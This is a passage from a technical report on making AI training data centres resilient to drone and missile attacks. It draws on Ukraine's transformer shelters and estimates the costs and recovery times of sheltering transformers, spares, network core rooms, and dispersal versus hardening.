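Kudrytskyi argues that sheltering a little over a third of the transformers is nearly enough, because Ukraine's transformers can carry two to three times what the country consumes. Engineers designed the grid for the 300 billion kilowatt-hours Ukraine used in 1991, and it now uses under 100 billion. If a share *f* of the transformers is under shelter and total capacity is *r* times what the country needs, the sheltered ones can carry everything when

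*f* × *r* ≥ 1

More than 70 of about 170 transformers were under shelter in November 2025, so *f* was roughly 0.41. That is enough to carry all consumption if *r* is at least 2.4. If *r* is only 2, the sheltered transformers could carry 82% of consumption, which is roughly what Kudrytskyi said. The formula ignores whether the surviving transformers are in the right places.

A data centre has no such surplus. Its owner pays for every transformer and wants to use most of what it buys. For a site that needs three transformers at full load, the illustrative numbers are:

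| Transformers installed | Shelters needed for full capacity | Shelters needed for half capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no spare) | 3 (100%) | 2 (67%) |
| 4 (N+1) | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) |
| 6 (2N) | 3 (50%) | 2 (33%) |

In every row, the site needs three shelters for full capacity. Redundancy lowers the percentage of transformers that need shelters but not the number, so copying Ukraine's "one third" would leave an ordinary N+1 site with one or two sheltered transformers and at most two-thirds of its power.

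At Ukrenergo's average price, three shelters would cost about $8 million, or 0.7% of the roughly $1.2 billion it takes to build a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States. Builders elsewhere may charge considerably more than Ukraine's, but even at three times the price the shelters would come to about 2%. A single site can therefore afford to shelter all the transformers it needs, whereas Ukraine had so many that it had to choose among them.

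An existing site faces the construction problem that Kudrytskyi describes in Ukraine, which could not switch off all its transformers at once to build around them. A site with one more transformer than it needs (N+1) can take them out of service one at a time without reducing its computing, but it has no spare during the work.

The site also depends on the utility's equipment. A sheltered transformer is useless if the utility's nearby substation has burned, and the site, unlike a national grid, may have no other route for its power. A second line from a different substation helps. The owner can also ask the utility what spares it holds, and might pay for some of them.

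### Cooling and backup generators

A transformer can sit in a concrete box because it gives off little heat. One that carries 100 megawatts might lose half a megawatt as heat, while the chillers and fans outside have to release nearly all of the 100 megawatts into the air.

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules of heat for each degree it warms. If, for illustration, the cooling air warms by 10 degrees, carrying away 100 megawatts takes 8,300 cubic metres of air a second (100,000 ÷ 12). At 3 metres a second, that air needs openings of about 2,800 square metres, more than a third of a football pitch. The transformer's half megawatt needs about 14 square metres, the size of a large garage door. A shelter with 2,800 square metres of openings would give little protection, and a closed one would overheat within minutes.

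The owner can still reduce the damage by protecting cooling in parts:

- Pumps, heat exchangers and control panels do not need open air, so they can go indoors behind strong walls.
- Chillers and fans can stand in several groups far apart.
- Gabions at the sides stop fragments from nearby explosions and leave the top open. They have to stand far enough away for air to get in.
- Nets overhead may stop some drones, though a fine mesh clogs with dust and reduces the airflow, so engineers should measure the effect on a hot day.
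- Spare fans, motors and cooling coils are much cheaper than spare chillers, and may be enough to repair a unit that fragments have punctured.

Many liquid-cooled racks accept fairly warm water, so in cool weather fans and radiators may also be able to do much of the cooling that chillers normally do. A site could therefore cope better with losing half its chillers in winter than a quarter of them in summer.

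Backup generators have the longest lead time after transformers, but a training site probably does not need to shelter all of them. Generators cover the hours or days when the grid fails. If a site can accept an occasional interruption, it can do without them and resume training from the last checkpoint when grid power returns. Generators matter far more to a site that serves customers around the clock. A campus that makes its own power with gas turbines has to protect the turbines as it would the main transformers.

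Diesel generators also cannot easily replace a missing transformer for months. As an illustration, a 100-megawatt site using about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour would burn some 650,000 litres of diesel a day, or more than 20 tanker loads. A 2-megawatt generator needs only about 13,000 litres a day and could run the pumps, lighting, fire alarms and dehumidifiers while crews clear the site. A small generator in its own shelter is therefore a better purchase than concrete around the whole row of generators.

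### Spares, shared reserves and early orders

Ukraine relies on spare equipment as well as concrete. Foreign aid worth nearly €623 million has bought repair materials, vehicles and 1,270 transformers and other high-voltage units, according to LB.ua (2026). Shmyhal says regional stores have sent out more than 8,000 tonnes of equipment and that crews can get facilities working again within days. Ponomarenko says the equipment is available, but repairs use so much of it that they still take time.

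The regional power companies have fared worse. Their transformers are smaller and easier to replace than Ukrenergo's, but most of the companies hold hardly any reserves, according to Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of the Energy Research Centre in Kyiv.

A spare transformer costs far less to hold than a spare rack of accelerators. POWER reports that power-transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019, so a spare bought five years ago would probably sell for more today, while a five-year-old GPU is nearly worthless. If a transformer costs $5 million and the owner borrows at 8% (illustrative figures), holding one costs about $400,000 a year plus storage and inspection. A spare has to match the site's voltages, capacity and electrical connections and fit its foundation, so the owner can keep fewer spares by ordering the same design for every site.

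Several owners can also share spare transformers. Energy Central describes Grid Assurance, an American company that stockpiles large grid equipment for subscribers. Suppose ten sites each have a 5% chance of needing a spare in a given year, and the risks are unrelated. Two shared spares would then be enough in about 98.8% of years, and each site would pay for a fifth of a transformer. In a war, one campaign may hit several members in a week, so a shared reserve works best when its members are in different countries. The contract should settle who gets the last spare.

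Mobile equipment can restore part of a site. Some utilities keep transformers on trailers for emergencies. As an illustration, a 40-megawatt trailer unit would let a 100-megawatt site restart at 40% of capacity. Ukraine has bought generators that crews can connect quickly to heating and water systems, but the first deliveries to Kyiv totaled nearly 12 megawatts, enough to run only about an eighth of such a site.

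An owner who is still building can order equipment early, so that on a growing campus the next building's transformers can serve as spares for the current one. The extra cost is a year or so of interest. The Emirati company Khazna ordered early for its planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said the company had bought equipment and moved it to the site before the fighting disrupted the region, with hundreds of items in weatherproof storage, and that construction went ahead without delivery delays. This is the company's own account, given partly to reassure customers. Weatherproof storage is enough to guard against late deliveries, which was Khazna's aim, but spares meant to survive an attack also need strong walls or a second location.

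Stored equipment is useful only if workers are available to install it. *Energy Resilience by Design*, a study of Ukraine's experience by the Green Deal Ukraine project, recommends that EU countries build strategic reserves, but its interviewees estimated a staff shortage of 25 to 30% at critical facilities, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* (2026). An owner needs a standing contract with installers for accelerators, and it should also cover heavy electrical work.

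### A protection order for a sample site

A hypothetical 100-megawatt training site has four transformers and needs three. A drone attack on the equipment yard destroys all four, along with the switchgear, the backup generators and half of the chillers, but the halls survive. New transformers take the average 128 weeks to arrive, switchgear takes 40, chillers 38 and generators 100. The other durations are guesses.

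| Days | Transformers | Switchgear | Chillers | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Obtaining | 896 | 280 | 266 | 700 |
| Installing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Testing | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Chain time | 961 | 345 | 326 | 750 |

With nothing protected, the site stays offline for 961 days. If shelters save three transformers, it restarts on day 345, when the new switchgear is ready. If the switchgear survives too, the site can restart after 20 days of clearing and, say, 10 of inspection. It then runs at half capacity until the new chillers start on day 326, and loses 178 compute-days in total (30 + 0.5 × 296). If the owner can fetch spare chillers from a distant store in 10 days, they start on day 70, and the loss falls to 50 compute-days (30 + 0.5 × 40).

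| Protection added, in order | Illustrative cost | Lost compute-days | Saved by this step | Cost per compute-day saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 961 | – | – |
| Shelters for three transformers | $8 million | 345 | 616 | $13,000 |
| Shelter for switchgear and control panels | $4 million | 178 | 167 | $24,000 |
| Spare chillers for half the load | $12 million | 50 | 128 | $94,000 |

The transformers need to be sheltered first. Sheltering the switchgear without them would save no time, because the site would still wait 961 days for replacement transformers. The table leaves out the generators because the site can train models without them.

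A missile could still break one of the shelters. If it destroys the transformer inside and the unsheltered fourth transformer is already lost, the site drops to two-thirds of its power for 961 days. A spare transformer stored far from the site would be running by day 75 and would save about 295 compute-days ((961 − 75) ÷ 3). At $6 million for the transformer and its storage, that is about $20,000 per compute-day saved. The spare is therefore a higher priority than the chillers, unless the owner thinks a missile breaking a shelter is less than about a fifth as likely as a drone attack on the yard.

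A sensible order for this site would be:

1. Move the fourth transformer away from the others, build fire walls between them, and put up gabions. This can start at once and costs little.
2. Build Level II shelters over three transformers.
3. Shelter the switchgear and control panels.
4. Buy one spare transformer of the same design and store it well away from the site.
5. Split the chillers into separate groups, stock fans and coils, and buy spare chillers if money remains.
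6. Shelter one small generator for the pumps, alarms and dehumidifiers.

The ranking depends heavily on the wait for a transformer. If Tarver is right and a new one takes 14 months (about 425 days), its chain shrinks to 490 days and the three shelters save 145 compute-days instead of 616. The shelters then cost about $55,000 per compute-day saved, more than the switchgear shelter but less than the chillers. The order of the steps stays the same, though.

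## Central network switches and cabling

Once a site has power and cooling again, its accelerators can run, but they cannot train one large model together until the network connects them. A few rooms of network equipment may serve the whole cluster, so they seem like natural places to protect with concrete.

### The tiers of the network

A strike that destroys a rack also destroys the switch trays that link its GPUs. Outside the racks, a large cluster commonly has three tiers of switches. First-tier switches connect to nearby accelerators, second-tier switches join first-tier switches into groups, and core switches join the groups.

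The lower two tiers of switches usually stand in the halls, close to the racks. Sheltering them separately would achieve little, because they are useless without the accelerators beside them. The core switches serve every hall and connect through optical fibre, so they can have their own room.

Older networks used larger and more specialised machines towards the top. *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture* (Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat, 2008) proposed the fat tree, which uses many identical cheap switches instead. Each switch has *k* ports. In the lower two tiers, half the ports face down towards the accelerators and half face up. These tiers are divided into *k* groups, each with *k*/2 switches from each tier, and every core switch has one link to each group.

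| | Formula | With 64-port switches |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | *k*³/4 | 65,536 |
| First-tier switches | *k*²/2 | 2,048 |
| Second-tier switches | *k*²/2 | 2,048 |
| Core switches | *k*²/4 | 1,024 |
| All switches | 5*k*²/4 | 5,120 |

The core is 1,024 ordinary switches, and losing a few of them hardly matters. At 16 to a rack, they would fill 64 racks, or a room of perhaps 200 square metres. But one warhead or fire could destroy the whole room.

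### Losing half the core

Each group of 1,024 accelerators has 1,024 links to the core. If an attack destroys half the core switches, each group keeps 512, so bandwidth between groups halves while traffic inside each group continues as before. Suppose the machines spend a share *x* of each training step waiting for data to cross the core, and a share *s* of the core survives. Training then runs at this fraction of its normal speed:

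speed = 1 ÷ (1 − *x* + *x*/*s*)

If the machines spend a fifth of each training step waiting for the network, losing half the core doubles that wait and slows training to 83% of normal speed (1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4)).

Two measurements give a rough idea of *x*, both from clusters in which each GPU has its own network card with four connections. In *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), cutting one connection of one card during a training run on 256 GPUs made each step less than 5% longer. That implies an *x* below 0.15, so losing half the core would leave at least 87% of the speed. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a 50,000-GPU run at OpenAI in which a faulty transceiver, the module that converts electrical signals to light, briefly cut one connection of one card in each of three machines. Throughput fell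 by about 25% for a minute. If lost bandwidth caused the whole drop, *x* is 1 and losing half the core would halve the speed, but some of the drop probably came from packets lost as the links went up and down. The calculations below assume that losing half the core leaves 70% of the speed, roughly the middle of this range.

These figures depend on software that spreads traffic evenly over the surviving links. When Khashab and colleagues disabled 10% of the links in a test network, bandwidth fell by 11%, while bandwidth on conventional Ethernet fell by more than the share of links lost. NVIDIA sells the system they tested. Araujo and colleagues report that a run on 75,000 GPUs continued through four reboots of top-tier switches. Losing a single switch is far less severe than losing half the core, and neither team tested a loss that large.

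### Losing all of it

Without any core, the cluster splits into 64 separate groups, and the big run stops unless engineers have prepared another way to continue.

One way to depend less on central switches is to reduce communication between groups of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes a method in which each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The system then merges the changes from whichever groups have reported, without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 independent groups. The team's real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

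If the core switches were lost, groups could exchange their weight changes over the site's ordinary data network. Over a 1 Tbit/s connection, a group would take 16 seconds to send 2 terabytes of weights (2,000 GB ÷ 125 GB/s). But 64 groups is four times as many as the team modelled, and changing methods mid-run would be risky, so developers should test this beforehand.

Engineers can also build a new core from surviving switches, because all the switches in a fat tree are alike. Each group contains 64 switches, so taking apart 13 groups yields 832, enough to connect the other 51 groups at full bandwidth. The owner can then run 80% of the accelerators (51 ÷ 64) as one cluster without buying any switches, and can reuse the transceivers from the dismantled groups. The new core still needs a room with power and cooling, and a great deal of fibre.

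### Planes, mirrors and links between buildings

The newest clusters have networks with fewer tiers of switches. Araujo and colleagues split each accelerator's 800 Gbit/s connection into eight 100 Gbit/s connections and build eight parallel networks, called planes. The same switch then has 512 slower ports instead of 64 fast ones, so two tiers can connect 131,072 accelerators. Each plane needs 512 first-tier and 256 top-tier switches, so all eight need 6,144, three-fifths of the 10,240 that two fat trees of 65,536 accelerators each would use. The top tier still has one switch for every 64 accelerators, so the room that holds it would be no smaller for a cluster of the same size.

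If the top tier occupies two rooms, the best way to divide the planes between them depends on the software. With Spectrum-X, network cards stop using a failed plane and shift traffic to the others within about 3 milliseconds, so each room could hold complete planes. OpenAI's software keeps the planes equally loaded, and a plane that had lost many links would limit the others, so it seems safer to put half of every plane in each room.

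Google, among others, uses optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another with tiny mirrors and do not read the data. They work at any signal speed, so a spare should remain usable after the owner upgrades the accelerators. Operators can also turn the mirrors to bypass a destroyed hall without moving a cable. However, few companies make these switches, and there is little public information on lead times.

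Some training runs span several buildings, and long links between them need special optical equipment. ServerNews' *Dell’Oro Group* reports that leading makers of this equipment are quoting delivery dates as late as 2028. An owner who depends on such a link should keep a spare set for both ends.

### What a new core costs, and how long it takes to arrive

Switch makers are struggling to meet demand. Arista, a leading switch maker, generally faces one-year lead times on its own purchases of parts, according to its chief financial officer (MarketBeat, *Arista Networks Reaffirms $18.5 Billion Outlook*), though its customers may wait more or less than that for switches. In August, Arista's president said supply was improving (Cooney, 2026, *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*). But according to a Chinese report on the same results, managers still called supply the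 main bottleneck, and shortages may last until 2028 (赵, *Arista Q2业绩超预期并大幅上调指引*). A year is a reasonable delivery time to plan for until the owner has a written quotation.

Transceivers may be harder to get. Lumentum, which makes optical components for them, says it is sold out until early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. Large buyers with long-term contracts will still receive deliveries, but an owner placing an emergency order has no such contract.

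Fibre arrives sooner for large buyers. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* (2026) reports lead times of 20 weeks for large buyers and up to a year for small ones, with an average price of about $6.30 per kilometre of fibre. The market has tightened since. In October the research firm TrendForce forecast that the type used inside data centres would average more than five times its 2025 price this year, according to Asianet Newsable's *GLW, VZ, COHR In Focus As AI Fiber Shortage Drives Prices Higher* (2026).

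A link with 16 fibres, each 200 metres long, uses 3.2 kilometres of fibre, which costs about $20 at the May price and $100 at five times that. The estimate below allows $150 for a finished cable with connectors. The transceiver price comes from RCR Wireless' *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (2026), which cites sales of 10 million fast modules for just over $5 billion in one quarter, or just over $500 each. The newest modules probably cost more than that. The switch price is a guess.

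| Core for 65,536 accelerators (illustrative) | Quantity | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 1,024 | $50,000 | $51 million |
| Transceivers at the core end | 65,536 | $500 | $33 million |
| Fibre cables | 65,536 | $150 | $10 million |

The total of $94 million is about 2% of what the accelerators would cost at $69,000 each.

### Laying and testing the cables

Khashab and colleagues call the network perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly, because it involves hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables. Construction dust gets into the connectors, and some links then work intermittently or not at all. After an explosion and a fire, a site will have more dust than most. They note that xAI's Colossus cluster reached full capacity in four months, but that figure covers the whole installation, and nobody seems to publish how long the cabling takes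 per link.

As an illustration, suppose technicians need an hour to mount each switch, ten minutes to lay, clean, plug in and label each cable, and another hour to repair each of the 3% that fail:

- switches: 1,024 hours
- cables: 65,536 ÷ 6 = 10,923 hours
- faults: 65,536 × 0.03 = 1,966 hours

Fifty technicians working eight hours a day would finish in 35 days (13,913 hours ÷ 400 hours a day). If each cable took half an hour, they would need 89 days. Cable bundles cut, labelled and tested at the factory save time, but only if their length suits the room where the new core will stand.

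Training can restart before every cable is installed, since a network that balances its traffic loses bandwidth roughly in proportion to the number of missing links. Araujo and colleagues start runs on 75,000 GPUs without first listing the broken links, because the software finds working paths within a couple of minutes.

### Settings, management servers and routes into the site

A replacement switch also needs its settings. In OpenAI's design, each switch has a fixed table of routes that engineers load at installation and almost never change. These tables and the wiring plan belong in the same off-site backup as the rest of the cluster configuration.

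Network-management servers load the settings, watch for faults and control who may log in to the switches. They fit in a rack or two, so the owner can run a duplicate set in another building. If they fail, training can continue for a while on fixed routes, but nobody can repair the network efficiently. Araujo and colleagues run a small testing program on every machine, and together these programs check each link every millisecond. After an attack, technicians could use the same program to find which of thousands of new cables are faulty.

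The fibre routes that connect the site to the outside world matter less for training, which stays within the cluster, but the site needs them to send checkpoints away and serve customers. IT之家's *AI 热潮推高光网络设备价格* (2026) summarises a warning from the network operator RETN that optical equipment for such routes now takes 12 to 15 months to arrive, and sometimes 18, up from three. Customers who used to ask for two routes now want at least four. Extra routes help only if they are physically separate, because a single shared duct can cut all of them. RETN says a line on a separate path costs up to €1,800 a month, compared with €600 for an ordinary one. A fast line for checkpoints may cost more but would still be a trivial expense for an AI developer. A site far from existing networks may have to involve operators two to five years ahead.

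### A strong room, two rooms or boxes in a warehouse

Suppose an attack destroys a core room but leaves the accelerators and power intact. Clearing the room takes 20 days, new switches take another year to arrive, and rebuilding the core takes 35 days, or 420 days in total. Spares stored off site take 5 days to fetch. The owner counts only the big training run as useful work until the core works again. If cable arrives in 20 weeks, the owner can rebuild the core from 13 dismantled groups and restart at 80% on day 195.

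A second room needs its own power and cooling. If each core switch draws 2 kilowatts, half the core needs about a megawatt, which would cost about $12 million at the average American construction price per megawatt. The shelter would cost, at a guess, several times what Ukraine pays to shelter one large transformer, because the room also needs cooling and access for staff.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Cost | Lost compute-days |
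|---|---|---|
| One room, nothing in store | – | 240 to 420 |
| One room, spare cables off site | $10 million | 132 |
| One room, a complete spare core off site | $94 million | 60 |
| Two rooms, nothing in store | $12 million | 126 |
| Two rooms, spare cables for one | $17 million | 54 |
| One sheltered room, spare cables off site | $20 million | 0 if the shelter holds, 132 if not |

With spare cables and one room, the site is offline for 60 days (20 + 5 + 35) and then runs at 80% until day 420, losing the equivalent of 132 days of full operation (60 + 0.2 × 360). If it has two rooms and no spare cables, and loses one room, it runs at 70% until day 420 and loses 126 days (0.3 × 420). Adding spare cables to the two-room design reduces the loss to 54 days (0.3 × 43 + 0.11 × 377). Half a core takes about 18 days to rebuild, so engineers can finish a partial rebuild by day 43 (20 + 5 + 18) with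 switches from seven dismantled groups, after which 89% of the accelerators run at full speed.

Spare cables are the best purchase. They cost $10 million and save 108 to 288 compute-days, or about $35,000 to $93,000 per compute-day saved. That would place them between the switchgear shelter and the spare chillers in the last section's protection order for a site of similar size. They should probably come a little later than their cost implies, because a strike is less likely to hit one small room than a yard full of equipment. A complete spare core costs another $84 million and saves only 72 more compute-days, and the switches lose value in storage.

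On these numbers, the shelter beats two rooms if its chance of failing is below about 41% (54 ÷ 132). Its chance of failing against drones is probably below that, judging by Ukraine's transformers. Nobody has good evidence for missiles, and against them two rooms at opposite ends of the site are the safer choice. Two rooms also protect against an ordinary fire or cooling failure inside one of them, which concrete does not. A sheltered core room still has to release two megawatts of heat through pipes or air openings that a strike can damage.

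Distance also adds delay. Light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so moving a core room 200 metres further from the halls adds about 2 microseconds to each trip to the core and back. In tests by Araujo and colleagues, a tiny message took 6.54 microseconds to cross the top tier. They found that this extra time hardly affects large transfers, but in simulations by Khashab and colleagues of exchanges among 256 machines, higher delays slowed training traffic considerably. The core rooms should therefore be at most a few hundred metres apart, which rules out keeping half the core in another town.

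The worst place for the network core is inside one of the compute halls. On a site with four equal halls, a strike on that hall would destroy a quarter of the accelerators and also disconnect the other three halls from one another. An owner who is still designing the site can avoid this cheaply by planning two core rooms outside the halls, with separate cable routes. If the site already has a single core room and the owner mainly fears drones, building concrete around it is reasonable, provided the spare cables are already in a warehouse.

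## How much sooner a project recovers, compared with hardened halls and dispersal

The earlier examples priced shelters, cables and spare chips one at a time. But an attack damages several things at once and the repairs overlap, so estimating how much time selective hardening saves requires an example of a whole campus.

This imaginary campus has 100,000 accelerators in four equal halls, one substation, one room of core switches and one storage building. Its 1,389 racks draw up to 194 megawatts (1,389 × 140 kW), about twice as much as the sample site in the transformer section. It would cost about $9.2 billion, with $6.9 billion for accelerators ($69,000 each) and $2.3 billion for everything else ($11.7 million per megawatt).

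### Four owners and three attacks

Four owners prepare the campus differently:

- The *unprotected* owner keeps a single copy of the weights, code and data, in the storage building.
- The *selective* owner shelters the transformers, switchgear and control panels, and stores spare breakers, chillers and network cables far away. This owner also keeps a 5% reserve of 5,000 accelerators (70 racks) in a distant warehouse, and 24 empty rack positions in each hall, so that any three halls have room for the whole reserve.
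- The *hardened* owner puts the halls, switches, storage, power and cooling inside strong structures.
- The *dispersed* owner splits the same chips over two distant sites of 50,000, each with its own substation, switch room and storage.

Every owner except the unprotected one sends a copy of its files to a distant store every day. Scaled up from the earlier estimates, the selective owner's shelters and spares cost about $65 million: $16 million for six transformer shelters, $10 million for switchgear, control panels and breakers, $24 million for chillers and $15 million for cables. The reserve costs another $350 million.

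In the first attack, drones destroy the transformers, breakers, switchgear, generators and half of the chillers, but leave the halls intact. In the second, missiles destroy one hall, the switch room and the storage building. In the third, missiles destroy all four halls, the switch room and the storage building. Each attack hits only one of the dispersed owner's two sites, unless stated otherwise.

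The estimate counts training as resumed when it continues from the last saved checkpoint, on the owner's machines or on 25,000 rented ones. Renting takes 45 days, with six weeks to get the machines and three days to load and test. Rented machines do not count towards capacity, because any of the four owners could rent them. A site's accelerators count as idle while its central network is down.

### The lead times

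The US average of 128 weeks for a power transformer dates from mid-2025 and may now be too low. Generator step-up transformers had lead times of more than 160 weeks in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 143 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Balaraman's Reuters report, *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*. These transformers raise the voltage of power leaving a power station, so only a campus that generates its own electricity needs them.

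The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the wait for the biggest units at three to five years. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order can take more than three years. But not every order takes over two years, according to The National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*, because the wait depends on the manufacturer, size, voltage and specification. The range below runs from 12 months for ordinary units (Rystad Energy) to four years for high-capacity ones (PwC).

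Balaraman also reports that high-voltage circuit breakers took 125 weeks to get in the second half of 2025, up from 77 in 2023. This changes the earlier advice, because the 100-megawatt example counted only ordinary switchgear, at 40 weeks. A campus that connects to a high-voltage line needs both, and the breakers take almost as long as the transformers.

Building a data centre above ground takes one and a half to three years according to Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, and roughly two according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*. Rebuilding the halls on a site that already has permits and a grid connection might be faster, or slower if crews first have to remove broken foundations.

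| Days (illustrative) | Short | Central | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| New transformers | 365 | 896 | 1,460 |
| New high-voltage breakers | 539 | 875 | 875 |
| New fibre cable | 140 | 140 | 365 |
| New core switches | 182 | 365 | 547 |
| New accelerators | 252 | 364 | 548 |
| Rebuilding halls | 548 | 730 | 1,095 |

The clearing times and the short and long waits for core switches are guesses. So are the times for installing and testing, which are 45 days for transformers, 30 for breakers, 35 for the core and 40 for a hall full of accelerators.

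### Drones hit the outdoor equipment

| Owner | Training resumes (day) | Half capacity (day) | Full capacity (day) | Lost compute-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 45, rented | 961 | 961 | 961 |
| Selective | 30 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Hardened | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dispersed | 1 | 0 | 961 | 481 |

The unprotected owner's accelerators are undamaged but have no power until the new transformers work on day 961 (20 + 896 + 45). If accelerators last five years, these are switched off for more than half that time.

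The selective owner needs 30 days for clearing and inspection, then runs at half capacity until the spare chillers start on day 70. This saves 911 compute-days, or 95% of the loss without protection. That result depends on the breakers. An owner who sheltered the transformers but lost the breakers would wait until day 925 (20 + 875 + 30), only 36 days sooner than with no protection.

The $350 million reserve doesn't help here because the drones destroyed no accelerators, and the cables don't help either. All the compute-days saved come from about $50 million of shelters, breakers and chillers, at a cost of about $55,000 per compute-day.

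Whether that is cheap depends on what a compute-day is worth. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates from a financial model that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A campus twice that size would lose about $1 billion for each year of delay, or $2.7 million a day. At that value, the $50 million pays for itself if the chance of such an attack during the campus's life is above 2% (50 ÷ (911 × 2.74)). Renting out all 100,000 accelerators at $4.00 an hour would bring in $9.6 million a day, but that is revenue before the costs of power, staff and chips, so the lower figure is safer for planning.

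The owner with hardened halls does slightly better if the inspection after the attack takes ten days and the cooling keeps working. The cooling could fail, though, because it has to release 194 megawatts of heat through openings that drones can also reach.

Dispersal alone does surprisingly badly against drones. Half the accelerators keep running, but the other half stay idle until the transformers are replaced, which takes as long as it does for the unprotected owner. If the dispersed owner also shelters the outdoor equipment at both sites, the loss falls from 481 compute-days to 25, which is half the selective owner's loss.

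All these figures assume that the attacker does not come back. Amazon's Emirati sites, which also lost power in drone attacks, were still closed nearly eight months later, partly because the war went on. An owner who protected only the critical parts loses a full day of compute for each extra day of clearing.

### Missiles destroy one hall, the switch room and storage

| Owner | Training resumes (day) | Half capacity (day) | Full capacity (day) | Lost compute-days |
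|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | about 270, from scratch | 195 | 790 | 378 |
| Selective | 45, rented | 60 | 790 | 264 |
| Hardened, structure holds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hardened, structure fails | 45, rented | 195 | 790 | 378 |
| Dispersed | 1 | 0 | 790 | 258 |

Three halls survive, but they cannot work together without core switches. The owner of the unprotected project waits 20 weeks for cable, then builds a new core with switches taken from a fifth of the surviving machines. This restores 60% of the original capacity on day 195. New core switches raise that to 75% on day 420, and the rebuilt hall opens on day 790 (20 + 730 + 40). The total loss is 195 + (0.40 × 225) + (0.25 × 370) = 378 compute-days.

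The selective owner already has the cable and restarts on day 60. By then seven crews have also installed the 70 reserve racks in the three surviving halls, which have 72 empty rack positions. The installation takes 30 days (70 racks × 3 days ÷ 7 crews) and raises capacity at restart from 60% to 64%. Capacity rises to 80% on day 420. The loss is 60 + (0.36 × 360) + (0.20 × 370) = 264 compute-days.

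Selective hardening therefore saves 114 compute-days, or 30%. The cables save 81 of them, at a cost of about $185,000 per compute-day. The reserve saves the other 33, which are worth about $90 million at Carnegie's value, not much more than the $70 million in value that the stored racks lose every year. On these assumptions, the reserve pays for itself only if computing is worth several times more to the owner after an attack than before it.

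In the earlier reserve calculation, the site was waiting for new chips. When a hall is destroyed, new chips arrive after about a year, but the building to house them isn't ready for another year. Faster chip deliveries or more spares therefore don't restore full capacity sooner unless there is somewhere to install them.

The unprotected owner also can't resume the training run, because the only copy burned with the storage building. If rebuilding the code and processed data takes about six months (a guess), they will be ready at about the same time as the network. Redoing the lost training, 45 days' worth on average, then takes 75 days at 60% capacity, so the project gets back to where it was around day 270. An owner with a daily copy loses half a day of training on average.

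Few hardened halls exist, so it is hard to judge how well they would withstand missiles. If the structure holds, the owner loses 10 compute-days. If it fails, the owner loses 378, the same as an unprotected owner, and possibly more if the rebuilt hall has to be as strong as the old one. The hardened owner loses less on average than the selective owner, who loses 264, if the chance of failure is below about 69% ((264 − 10) ÷ (378 − 10)). This comparison ignores the years it may take to build hardened halls.

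### Missiles destroy all four halls

| Owner | Training resumes (day) | Half capacity (day) | Full capacity (day) | Lost compute-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | about 360, from scratch | 790 | 790 | 790 |
| Selective | 45, rented | 790 | 790 | 755 |
| Hardened, structure holds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hardened, structure fails | 45, rented | 790 | 790 | 790 |
| Dispersed, one site destroyed | 1 | 0 | 790 | 395 |
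| Dispersed, both destroyed | 45, rented | 790 | 790 | 790 |

All the halls reopen on day 790 if there are enough builders to work on four at once. The selective owner's reserve survives but can't be installed, because the empty rack positions burned with the halls. If the owner can lease and fit out a small hall in 90 days, the reserve supplies 5% of capacity for the remaining 700 days and saves 35 compute-days, about 4% of the loss.

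With a distant copy, the selective owner resumes training on rented machines on day 45. The unprotected owner could rent the same machines but has nothing to load onto them. That owner needs six months to rebuild the code and data, then another 180 days to redo the lost 45 days of training on a quarter of the original number of accelerators. The copy therefore saves about 315 days and costs perhaps $100,000 a month to store.

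These results are mostly what a planner would expect. The savings are large when drones hit the yard, partial when a hall burns, and almost zero for capacity when every hall is destroyed. The last result holds only if the power equipment survives. If the attack also destroys the transformers, the unprotected owner waits until day 961 for power, 171 days after the halls are finished. An owner with transformers in a distant warehouse avoids that wait and saves 206 compute-days in all (961 − 755), about a fifth of the loss. That owner needs a full set in storage, because concrete built against drones probably won't protect the transformers on site.

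Moving into a finished building elsewhere would save far more time. If the owner could lease halls with enough power, capacity would return once new accelerators arrived and crews installed them, on about day 404 (364 + 40), which is 386 days sooner. Yandex recovered this way on a smaller scale. Few places have halls with 194 megawatts available, but an owner can secure land, permits and a grid connection for a second campus long before building it.

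### The inputs that matter most

The next table gives the lost compute-days with all inputs at their short and long values.

| Attack | Unprotected | Selective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor equipment | 961 (579–1,595) | 50 (40–120) | 911 (539–1,475) |
| One hall, switches and storage | 378 (295–701) | 264 (188–436) | 114 (107–265) |
| All four halls | 790 (598–1,225) | 755 (573–1,168) | 35 (25–57) |

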